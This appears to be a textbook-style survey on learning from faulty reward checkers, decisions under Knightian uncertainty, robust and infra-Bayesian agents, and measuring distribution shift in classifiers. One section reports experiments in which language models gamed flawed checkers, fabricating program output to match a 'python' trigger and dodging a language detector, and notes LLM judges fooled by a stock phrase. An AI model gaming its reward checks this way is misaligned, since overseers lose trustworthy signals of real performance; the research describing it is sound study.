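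The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. For inactive labels, they used text that the model was very unlikely to write. For active ones, they used wrong answers that the model had just given. The average scores on six mathematics tests, compared with 24.8 before training, were:

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
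| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model gained 11 points with 90 per cent inactive labels, even though only 80 problems had a usable answer. With 90 per cent active labels, it ended up worse than it began. Between 30 and 70 per cent, results for the two kinds differed by less than 2 points. The active labels are harsher than the errors in a real answer key because they followed the model's latest mistakes. A wrong answer of 15 printed in a key stops affecting training once the model no longer answers 15.

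Random numbers did far more harm in Zhu and Kang's experiment than would be expected of inactive labels. This may be because their data contained no right answers, and because a random number between 1 and 1,000 occasionally matches a model's wrong answer. In a group of 16, a single accepted answer has an advantage of 3.87, so even rare matches can have a large effect.

The model can learn from a dataset with half its labels wrong because it uses the same weights for every question, so practice on correctly labelled problems also helps it with the wrongly labelled ones. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate at about the same pace on both groups. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind.

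They use this early progress to repair the labels. If the model's most common answer to a question has become more common over several rounds and matches its most common answer in the past, that answer replaces the label. In the example, 12 would replace 15 if its share kept rising. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 for active labels and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive ones. With 90 per cent active labels, it only returned the model to about its starting score (25.1). The method also risks replacing a correct label with a mistake if the model grows steadily more confident in that mistake.

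### Errors that the model can exploit

A checker can also make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. Suppose the delivery robot's position sensor registers a completed crossing whenever the robot drives over a metal manhole cover. The robot can then collect its reward by driving to the cover, and the error becomes more frequent as it learns to do this.

Egashira and colleagues studied such systematic errors with sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true answer. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started with about 20 per cent of answers right and reached 90 per cent with a perfect checker. They then built different faults into the checker:

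| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Plateau at a lower score |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau at a lower score |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to almost no right answers |

The models could avoid the false rejections. When the checker rejected right answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. If a model couldn't avoid a fault, such as a checker rejecting every answer in one subject, it would have nothing to learn from in that subject.

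False acceptances were more harmful because the models learned to trigger them. With the checker that accepted close answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because they changed the rest of the answer in different ways. A model that starts with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, but the model rewarded for "python" began writing program code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a perfect checker. If the trigger was common at the start and this average was negative, training collapsed. If the average was positive, training usually reached a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average died out.

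The sign of $J$ does not predict the collapse. A checker that accepts every answer containing "python" still accepts all the right ones, so its TPR is 1 and $J$ can never be negative. Rad and colleagues' equation assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance, but here the chance depends on how the model writes, which the model can change. Made-up program output earns as much as a correct calculation, so the model no longer gets extra reward for calculating correctly.

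For the same reason, a checker's error rate before training doesn't reliably predict how well the models will do after it. In another test, the checker accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It made fewer mistakes at the start than the checker that accepted both, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the models learned from the one-sided rewards to overestimate or underestimate.

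These experiments used one simple task and faults chosen by the researchers, but real checkers have similar weaknesses. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which language models used as checkers accepted 35 to 67 per cent of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step", a phrase that a model could easily learn to use. In their own tests, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 41.1 when a rule-based program checked its answers and 29.6 when a small language model did. Rule-based programs mostly make the less dangerous mistake of rejecting right answers. The two checkers also differ in other ways, so we can't conclude from this comparison alone that false acceptances caused the gap.

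It may be practical to use a perfect checker for part of the training. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, learning that had plateaued was mostly just delayed. In the case that had collapsed, this only slowed the decline, and they had to use the perfect checker at every second step to prevent it. The models usually kept the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

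## When probabilities cannot be given

A designer needs a faulty checker's error rates to correct for its mistakes, and can estimate them by rechecking a sample of its answers. Sometimes there is no data to sample: the delivery robot's makers know that its wheels may slip on wet leaves, but before the first autumn they have no records to calculate how often.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A roulette player faces risk, because the odds follow from the wheel. Someone who has no way to work out the odds faces uncertainty, now usually called Knightian uncertainty. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, give the example of whether the US president in six years will be a Democrat.

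### Ellsberg's urn

Forty years after Knight, Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people treat the two situations differently, and that no single set of probabilities can explain their choices. His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. As Econport, a university teaching site, describes it, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

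| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. Suppose such a person believes that black has probability $b$, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − b. Preferring A to B means that b is less than 1/3. Preferring D to C means that

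$$\frac{2}{3} > \frac{1}{3} + \left(\frac{2}{3} - b\right)$$

so b is greater than 1/3. No value of b fits both choices. How much the person values money makes no difference, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

The choices also conflict with the theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. According to Savage, a payment that two bets share should not affect the choice between them. C and D are the same as A and B, except that they both also pay $100 on yellow.

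In the abstract of *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), Ellsberg calls these people's behaviour deliberate and orderly, and suggests that they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

### One prior or several

A Bayesian would object that the person can assign a probability to every possible mixture of black and yellow balls, as with the unknown pack of cards. If each number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the average is 30, so black has a probability of 1/3. A and B are then equally good, and so are C and D. Other priors can favour one option in each pair, but none supports the common pair of choices. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that, on this view, an agent that can't settle on a prior is irrational.

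A coin toss strengthens the objection. If the person tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow, the chance of winning is ½b + ½(2/3 − b) = 1/3 for any urn. This equals the chance of winning with a bet on red, so not knowing the mixture is no disadvantage as long as both colours are available.

The reply is that an invented prior is a poor basis for a confident decision. Grau-Moya and colleagues take an example from the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, who ask whether Cydophines are also Abordites. Someone who has never heard either word could answer "50 per cent", but "I have no idea" would be more accurate.

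Gilboa and Schmeidler had proposed a rule for such cases in 1989. The agent keeps a set $\Delta$ of priors instead of one. For each action, it finds the prior that gives the lowest expected reward, and then it picks the action for which this lowest value is highest:

$$\max_a \min_{p \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_p[r \mid a]$$

If the set includes every mixture of balls, the lowest expected winnings are $33 for A, nothing for B, $33 for C and $67 for D. The rule picks A and D, as many people do. It also values the coin toss at $33, the same as A, because the toss wins a third of the time under every prior in the set.

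An agent following this rule acts as if the worst case were certain, whereas Ellsberg's description gives the worst case only part of the weight. Suppose an agent gives three quarters of the weight to its best estimate, an even split of black and yellow, and one quarter to the worst case. It values B at $25 and C at $58, so it still prefers A and D.

The rule explains the choices but doesn't show whether they are wise. It also still requires an arbitrary decision, since somebody has to choose the set of priors. If the set is very wide, an agent may refuse anything that could conceivably go wrong. This problem should shrink with experience. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that the priors in the set become more alike as the agent observes more, and once they are equal, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary expected value.

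### Planning for the worst transitions

In reinforcement learning, the unknown probabilities are often those of the next state. Two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the robust Markov decision process for this case. It replaces the transition function with a set of possible ones. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the probability distributions that the next state might follow after action $a$ in state $s$, the Bellman equation becomes

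$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

The delivery robot that can go slowly or fast shows the effect. If its makers can say only that the chance of getting stuck when going fast is between 5 and 20 per cent, always going fast could be worth as little as 9.3. The robot should therefore go slowly, which is worth 10.

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action, so the worst case in one place does not restrict the worst case in another. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the robot has to cross a bridge and come back on a windy day, and a crossing uses 6 units of battery against the wind and 2 with it. If the wind is steady, the round trip uses 8 units whichever way it blows. With separate minima, the robot plans for a headwind in both directions, which would use 12 units, so with 10 units of charge it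 would refuse a trip that it could always complete.

Researchers accept this because it keeps the calculation manageable. The values that the Bellman equation takes from successor states don't include which wind was used to calculate them. If the wind has to be the same everywhere, the program can no longer solve the problem one state at a time. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes independent sets for each state and action as a common assumption for this reason. The error is at least on the safe side, because the calculated value can't be higher than the true worst case.

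### Randomised simulators

A more common way to prepare a robot for unknown conditions is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's friction, masses or other settings between training runs. Herremans and colleagues note that this still optimises for the average case rather than the worst.

The two methods can lead to opposite actions from the same information. If the simulator draws the chance of getting stuck uniformly from between 5 and 20 per cent, always going fast is worth about 13.0 on average, compared with 10 for going slowly. A robot trained this way goes fast, while one using the robust Bellman equation goes slowly.

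A robot with memory can do better than either, because it can track how often it gets stuck and adjust its speed. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents with memory, when trained on many randomly drawn tasks, come to act like ideal Bayesians whose prior is the distribution the tasks were drawn from. The engineer who decides how often the simulator produces wet leaves is therefore choosing the robot's prior.

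If the simulator's mixture resembles the streets where the robots will work, the average is the better target, because a company with a thousand robots will earn roughly the average. The worst case matters more when the mixture is a guess, or when a single failure would do more harm than many good days could offset.

### A budget for pessimism

Designers usually build the set around a nominal model, their best single estimate of the transitions. They include every distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, often measured by the KL divergence. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the agent more pessimistic. With $\epsilon = 0$, the agent relies on the nominal model alone. If the robot's nominal chance of getting stuck is 10 per cent, $\epsilon = 0.044$ allows for a chance of up to 20 per cent. The robot switches from fast to slow when $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.033.

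A program doesn't need to search through the whole set. For a KL budget around a nominal model $P_0$, the lowest expected value of the next state equals

$$\max_{\tau > 0} \left\{ -\tau \ln \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[e^{-V(s')/\tau}\right] - \tau \epsilon \right\}$$

which the program can estimate from ordinary simulator runs. The worst distribution multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by $e^{-V/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to one, so states with low values become more likely. For the robot that always goes fast with a budget of 0.044, the best $\tau$ is about 7.3. The multipliers are then 0.28 for moving and 0.63 for stuck, which turns the nominal 90 and 10 per cent into 80 and 20.

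The same $\tau$ is also the rate at which the worst-case value of the next state falls as the budget, and with it the caution, increases. If the budget rises by 0.01, this value falls by about 0.073.

A set defined by a KL budget never includes an event that the nominal model rules out, because reweighting a probability of zero still gives zero. Herremans and colleagues instead limit how far the next state can move from the predicted one, which can include states that the nominal model would never produce.

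A large budget can also spoil training, because an agent that expects the worst from every action has little to learn from. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, therefore raise the budget gradually, using the price to set the pace. After each round of training, the budget becomes

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon + \lambda \left[\, 2\alpha(\epsilon_{\text{target}} - \epsilon) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{\tau} \,\right]$$

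where $\bar\tau$ is the average price, which a neural network estimates, $\lambda$ is a step size and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards the target. The budget rises when the pull is stronger than the price. The pull is zero at the target itself, so the budget settles below the target as long as caution costs anything. The final policy may therefore have trained with a smaller set than the designer asked for.

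Satheesh and colleagues report that their method raised returns by 24.1 per cent on average. They tested it with three learning algorithms on simulated robots, with random errors in the actions, the observations or the physics. The table shows average returns for PPO when the simulator rescaled each physical setting by up to 30 per cent.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Large fixed budget | Budget raised linearly | Budget paced by the price |
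|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 856 | 998 | 617 | 1,602 |
| Walker2d | 915 | 393 | 637 | 1,078 |
| Hopper | 562 | 394 | 585 | 654 |
| Humanoid | 132 | 137 | 146 | 219 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, training with a large fixed budget gave lower returns than ordinary training, even though the budget was meant for problems like the changed physics. Pacing the budget avoided this loss and gave the highest average on all four robots.

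It is less clear that the method made the policies more robust. As the changes in physics grew from 10 to 50 per cent, the paced policies kept 40 per cent of their return on HalfCheetah, compared with 26 per cent for ordinary PPO. But PPO kept slightly more on Hopper (38 per cent against 37) and more on Walker2d (38 per cent against 32). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better training overall. The Humanoid scores are too low to show much, given that Zhang and colleagues' ordinary Humanoid policy scored more than 5,000 on true readings. The method trains for the worst case, but the tests drew the errors at random and so measured average performance under changed conditions.

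Herremans and colleagues choose the budget only after training. Their agent already has a policy and a learned model of its surroundings. Before each action, it uses the model to plan several steps ahead, shifting each predicted state by up to a fixed distance in the direction that looks worst. In Hopper, larger distances made the agent more robust up to a point, and then performance dropped. The agent also has to stop planning where an ensemble of models disagrees. Without that check, it did worse than the original policy on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The method has no formal guarantee, because "worst" refers to values the agent learned under normal conditions.

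None of these methods determines how large the set should be. One option is to estimate its size from data. *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (Li, Fei and Fei, 2025), a theoretical paper on continuous control, describes splitting the records into batches, calculating the variance in each, and using the smallest and largest variances as limits. The robot's makers could do this with monthly records of wheel slip, but if all the records are from summer, the limits will be too narrow for November.

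### Infra-Bayesian agents

Agents that choose by the worst case may abandon their plans when they get new information. Suppose someone plans to take bet D rather than C, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule recommends, and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. C now wins on red and D on black. If the urn holds $n$ black balls, the chance of red is 30/(30 + n), which is never below 1/3, while the chance of black may be 0. Applying the rule to the updated probabilities, the person switches to C, even though the original plan already took into account that the ball might not be yellow.

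Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, has an update rule designed to prevent such reversals. When an observation rules something out, the agent still counts the reward it would have earned there, weighted by its probability, and adds it to the value of each prior. In the urn, a yellow ball would have contributed $100 × (60 − n)/90 to either bet. With this included, D is worth $67 for every n, and C is worth only $33 if all 60 balls are black, so the person keeps to D. The drawback is that a prize the person can no longer win still affects the choice. If the original bets had been A and B, which pay nothing on yellow, the person would respond to the same news by betting on red.

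Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It averages over the possibilities for which a prior seems reasonable and takes the worst case over the rest.

In their first example, the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step for unknown reasons, so past results don't help predict future ones. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The researchers compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme case, and some of these agents choose the first arm. The researchers concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would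 also have chosen the second arm, so the example shows the harm of a bad prior rather than a general weakness of having one.

### The trap bandit

Their main experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a safe world, the agent only has to find out which arm is which. In a risky world, the better arm also carries an occasional penalty of 1,000. The published figures imply a 1 per cent chance of this penalty per pull and 100 pulls per run. The expected reward from that arm is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other.

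The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but none to whether the world is safe. It compares the arms in the worse of the two worlds, where the higher-paying arm is worth −9.3 and the lower-paying arm is worth 0.3, so it chooses the lower-paying arm. The Bayesian agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always pull the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy given full knowledge of the world.

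| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.00 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the Bayesian agent with the badly wrong prior suffered a catastrophe about 16 times as often as the infra-Bayesian agent. It had little chance to correct its mistake in time, because a trapped arm looks like a good one until it produces a loss of 1,000. An agent that always pulled the trapped arm would hit a catastrophe within 100 pulls about 63 per cent of the time, which is close to the Bayesian agent's measured rate. Thompson sampling, which chooses arms partly at random, hardly helped (a rate of 0.645).

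With the correct prior, the Bayesian did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, but the prior didn't need to be close to correct. Once the agent knows which arm pays more, that arm is worth $0.7 - 10q$, where $q$ is the probability that the world is risky. This is less than 0.3 whenever $q$ is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian who thought the chance of a risky world was only 5 per cent would therefore start by avoiding the trap, even though the true figure was 99 per cent. The published results cover only priors of 1 and 99 per cent, so they don't include the moderate guesses a cautious designer would probably make.

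The last two rows show how much reward the infra-Bayesian agent loses by being cautious. In a mostly safe setting, its median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It gave up 0.4 per pull in a safe world to avoid an expected loss of 0.1 (a 1 per cent chance of a risky world, times a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000). That is a lot to give up if 1,000 is the right measure of the harm, but it may not be if the harm is a death to which the designers assigned too small a loss.

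Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing 1. The agent correctly left the open box behind whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent. But the agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this test involved no unknown probabilities.

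The study is a proof-of-concept workshop paper. All its problems are stateless, meaning that an action affects the immediate reward but not the situation the agent faces next. The agent also considers only a few hypotheses. A robot crossing a street needs many steps of planning and a neural network, both of which Aryal and colleagues leave to future work.

### Learning how cautious to be

Someone has to build the worst case into all of these agents. Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind instead tried to train agents to be cautious. Their agents chose between two urns of ten marbles, where a green marble gave a reward of 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0.

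To make an agent averse to risk when probabilities are known, the researchers had the simulator multiply the probability of each outcome by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the agent's own estimate of the outcome's value. With $\beta = -1$, an urn of five red and five green marbles produces red, the worse outcome, about 88 per cent of the time instead of 50. An agent trained this way usually chose an urn of white marbles. The reweighting is the same as in the worst case for a KL budget, with $\tau = 1$. Aversion to risk and distrust of the nominal model can therefore lead to the same behaviour, so the agent's choices may not reveal which one the designer intended.

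The researchers used a different method when probabilities or payoffs were unknown. They trained an ensemble of 20 agents on red, green and white marbles. They then added blue marbles, which the ensemble had never encountered, and trained another policy that received only the average and spread of the ensemble's value estimates. This policy could therefore learn how to act when the agents disagreed. The researchers tested it by replacing the blue marbles with yellow ones, which were new to the whole system.

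The ensemble's estimates spread out more as the number of yellow marbles rose. The top policy avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had given it a reward of −1 in training, and preferred those urns if blue marbles had given it a reward of 1 or 2. The same happened when the agent walked around a small grid collecting marbles. After bad experiences with blue marbles, it picked up fewer of the unfamiliar grey ones and slightly fewer of the green ones it knew to be good.

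The training therefore teaches the agent to seek or avoid novelty depending on how earlier novelties turned out, as a person who became ill after trying new mushrooms may avoid others. This is useful only if the new marbles bring similar rewards to the earlier ones, and nothing about a yellow marble indicates whether it will be like a blue one. The method also fails if the ensemble's members all make the same confident prediction about something new, as they might about the frozen canal.

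## Distribution shift and how it is measured for classifiers

A classifier's uncertainty may not reveal that conditions have changed, so researchers measure how much accuracy it keeps on data that differ from its training data. Which of two classifiers is rated more robust can depend on the measure, because measures average over different images and use different baselines.

### Four kinds of shift in an X-ray department

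Let $x$ be a chest X-ray and $y$ the diagnosis, either "collapsed lung" or "no collapse". A hospital trains a classifier on its own images and then sends it to a second hospital. Distribution shift is any difference between the two hospitals in the joint distribution

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

where $p(x)$ describes how often each kind of image occurs, $p(y)$ how common each diagnosis is, and $p(y \mid x)$ how likely each diagnosis is for a given image.

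Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$. The second hospital X-rays more of its patients in bed with a portable machine, so more of its images are grey and tilted, but a radiologist would give any one image the same diagnosis at either hospital.

Label shift changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$. If the second hospital has a busy emergency department, it sees more collapsed lungs, though they look the same as elsewhere. Suppose a dark rim appears in 80 per cent of images of collapsed lungs and in 10 per cent of the others. Where 5 per cent of patients have a collapsed lung, the probability of a collapse given a dark rim is

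$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

Suppose a classifier is trained where 5 per cent of cases are positive and used where 20 per cent are, and nothing else changes. It would then underestimate the risk, giving a probability of 0.30 to a case whose true probability is 0.67. Engineers who know the new rate can fix this without retraining by multiplying the classifier's odds by 4.75.

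Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$. For example, a new guideline might count tiny pockets of air, which doctors used to ignore, as a collapsed lung. The hospital could not detect this shift from the images alone, because $p(x)$ may be unchanged.

Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups that were already in the training data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of lung images in which collapsed lungs often appeared with a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. If 80 of every 100 collapsed lungs in the training data have a tube, a classifier that looks only for tubes finds those 80, but it finds none among patients who have not yet been treated. The tube is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data without being part of what makes the label correct. Subpopulation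 shift can change $p(x)$, $p(y)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ at once.

### One table, two winners

The best-known test of covariate shift is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It adds blur, fog, noise and other corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) lists 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its mean corruption error is

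$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{model})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

AlexNet, an image network from 2012, is the reference. Dividing by its errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Lower values are better, and a model with as many errors as AlexNet gets 100 per cent.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. It suits subpopulation shift. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines that task as doing well on even the worst-case subpopulation.

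Effective robustness, which Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on familiar data predicts. Researchers first fit a curve $\beta$ to a set of ordinary models, then calculate

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})$$

The following table uses invented figures, in per cent, for two X-ray classifiers and a reference network.

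| Invented figures | Model A | Model B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the familiar hospital | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Error on blurred images | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Error on noisy images | 30 | 36 | 60 |
| Accuracy at the new hospital, tube matches diagnosis (900 images) | 90 | 82 | – |
| Accuracy at the new hospital, tube doesn't match (100 images) | 40 | 72 | – |

With only two corruptions at one severity each, the mean corruption error is ½(20/40 + 30/60) = 50 per cent for A and ½(28/40 + 36/60) = 65 per cent for B. Overall accuracy at the new hospital is 85 per cent for A and 81 per cent for B, so A does better on both measures.

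B has better worst-group accuracy than A, 72 per cent against 40, and better effective robustness. If the line through ordinary models is $\beta(a) = 1.5a - 51$, it predicts 87 per cent for A and 75 per cent for B. A scores 2 points below its prediction, and B scores 6 points above.

A's lower corruption error comes from its lower error on clean data. If we count only the errors that the corruptions add, and divide them by those they add for the reference network, A scores 57.5 per cent and B scores 55 per cent. An average over corruptions can also hide a model's complete failure on one of them, such as fog.

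Effective robustness has the opposite weakness, since B scores higher on it despite making 190 mistakes per 1,000 patients at the new hospital, compared with 150 for A. The score also depends on which ordinary models the researchers used to fit the line.

Worst-group accuracy misses any poorly classified subgroup that nobody has thought to label. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that accuracy on some subgroups, including in medical data, can be unacceptably low even when average accuracy is high. The measure is also imprecise for small groups. With 100 images, A's 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points.

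The hospital should still choose B, because the 100 mismatched images include the untreated collapsed lungs, which it most needs the classifier to find.

### Whether the tests still separate models

ImageNet-C was a fair test of unfamiliar conditions when networks trained only on the clean ImageNet photographs. Many now train on large collections of web images, which contain plenty of blur, noise and fog. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and found that scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off. A good score may therefore show only that a model has seen such images before. The same doubt applies to effective robustness, since a model can score above the line just by training on images like the shifted ones.

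The replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers. One large web-trained network correctly classified 99.8 per cent of undistorted images, 88.2 per cent of those with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, 45.2 per cent of the mosaics and 24.6 per cent of the images with stickers. Training on the same distortions raised accuracy to 80.6 per cent on the mosaics and 67.4 per cent on the images with stickers, so most of the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified.

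Li and colleagues take the lower scores as one sign that their images are less familiar, although familiar images can also be hard. A standard measure of the distance between two image collections provides better evidence. By this measure, the web images were about 70 units from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C.

Nineteen students also classified LAION-C images, seeing each one for 2.5 seconds. The best model was far more accurate than the best student on stickers, checkerboards and overlaid geometric shapes, and about as accurate on the other three distortions, although people did better on the strongest version of one of them. The models and people tended to make different mistakes. The newest systems in the comparison included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, so the results don't show how hard LAION-C is for the models of late 2026.

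ImageNet-C is still useful. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used network trained on web images and their captions, still loses accuracy on Gaussian noise from severity 3 and on shot noise, the graininess of dim photographs, from severity 4. Only these two corruptions lowered accuracy consistently across different networks. The researchers left out severity 5 because it often hides the object completely, and a wrong answer is then hardly a failure of robustness.

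WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten real-world datasets, covers natural shifts and includes satellite images and tissue slides from different hospitals. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that methods that excel on synthetic shifts can still lose a lot of accuracy on natural ones. Methods designed for new domains may not help much either. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets under equal conditions and found that careful ordinary training was as good as any of them.

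Tests that use spurious features still show clear differences between methods. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used three such tests, including Waterbirds, in which land and water birds mostly appear against matching backgrounds. It combined the spurious features with a shortage of images from the new domain. Most existing methods did poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's method improved on ordinary training by 38.9 per cent on Waterbirds but by only 6.6 per cent on coloured digits.

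Training that improves accuracy on such a test can reduce accuracy on other data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two models that take both images and text, varying the share of training images that had spurious features. As the share rose, the models became more accurate on new images of this kind and less accurate on ordinary ones.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness needs a line for comparison, and such lines are common. In 2020 and 2021, Taori, John Miller and their colleagues plotted the accuracy of many models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets the points lay close to a rising line, a pattern that researchers call accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define it as the existence of a number $a$ and a small $\epsilon$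 such that, for every model $f$,

$$\bigl|\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f))\,\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near its ends. It maps 50 per cent to 0, 84 per cent to 1 and 98 per cent to about 2, so a rise from 84 to 98 per cent covers about the same distance as a rise from 50 to 84 per cent. If $a$ is positive, the two accuracies rise together.

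If this pattern always held, designers could improve accuracy on familiar data and expect accuracy on shifted data to improve too. Many researchers also concluded from the pattern that spurious features do little harm in practice. A classifier that relied on chest tubes, for example, would gain accuracy at the first hospital and lose it at the second, so a plot of many such classifiers would show a falling line.

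The pattern was never universal. For example, models with equal accuracy on familiar slides of tumour tissue differed widely in accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

### How wrong labels reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which classifiers with higher accuracy on the original distribution tend to have lower accuracy on the shifted one. This happens when the training labels contain mistakes, the network fits every one of them, and the images contain spurious or irrelevant features that it can use to fit them.

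Their first experiment used coloured versions of the MNIST handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5. The researchers gave some training images the wrong label and coloured the digits so that colour was linked to the label. The link held for 35 per cent of images in one part of the training data, 70 per cent in another and 10 per cent in the shifted test. They trained small networks of many widths until each network made no errors on the training set. The networks that did better on familiar digits also did better on shifted ones when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on shifted ones when many were wrong.

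The second experiment used satellite images. The researchers linked the kind of object to the region of the world, so that 90 per cent of training images followed the pairing. They also corrupted each training label with a probability of 0.5. The shifted test set came from WILDS and contained images taken after a certain date. The researchers trained more than 400 models (an appendix gives nearly 400) of five standard designs, with different widths and training settings.

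| Training on satellite images | Relation between familiar and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, fitted exactly | Rising |
| Corrupted labels, fitted exactly | Falling |
| Corrupted labels, not fitted exactly | Rising, but more weakly |
| Corrupted labels, no link between object and region | Almost none |

The relation in these images reversed only when the data had both wrong labels and a spurious feature. The third row covers models that the researchers stopped training early, made narrower or trained with stronger penalties on large weights. Designers can therefore avoid much of the problem by ending training before the network memorises the wrong labels.

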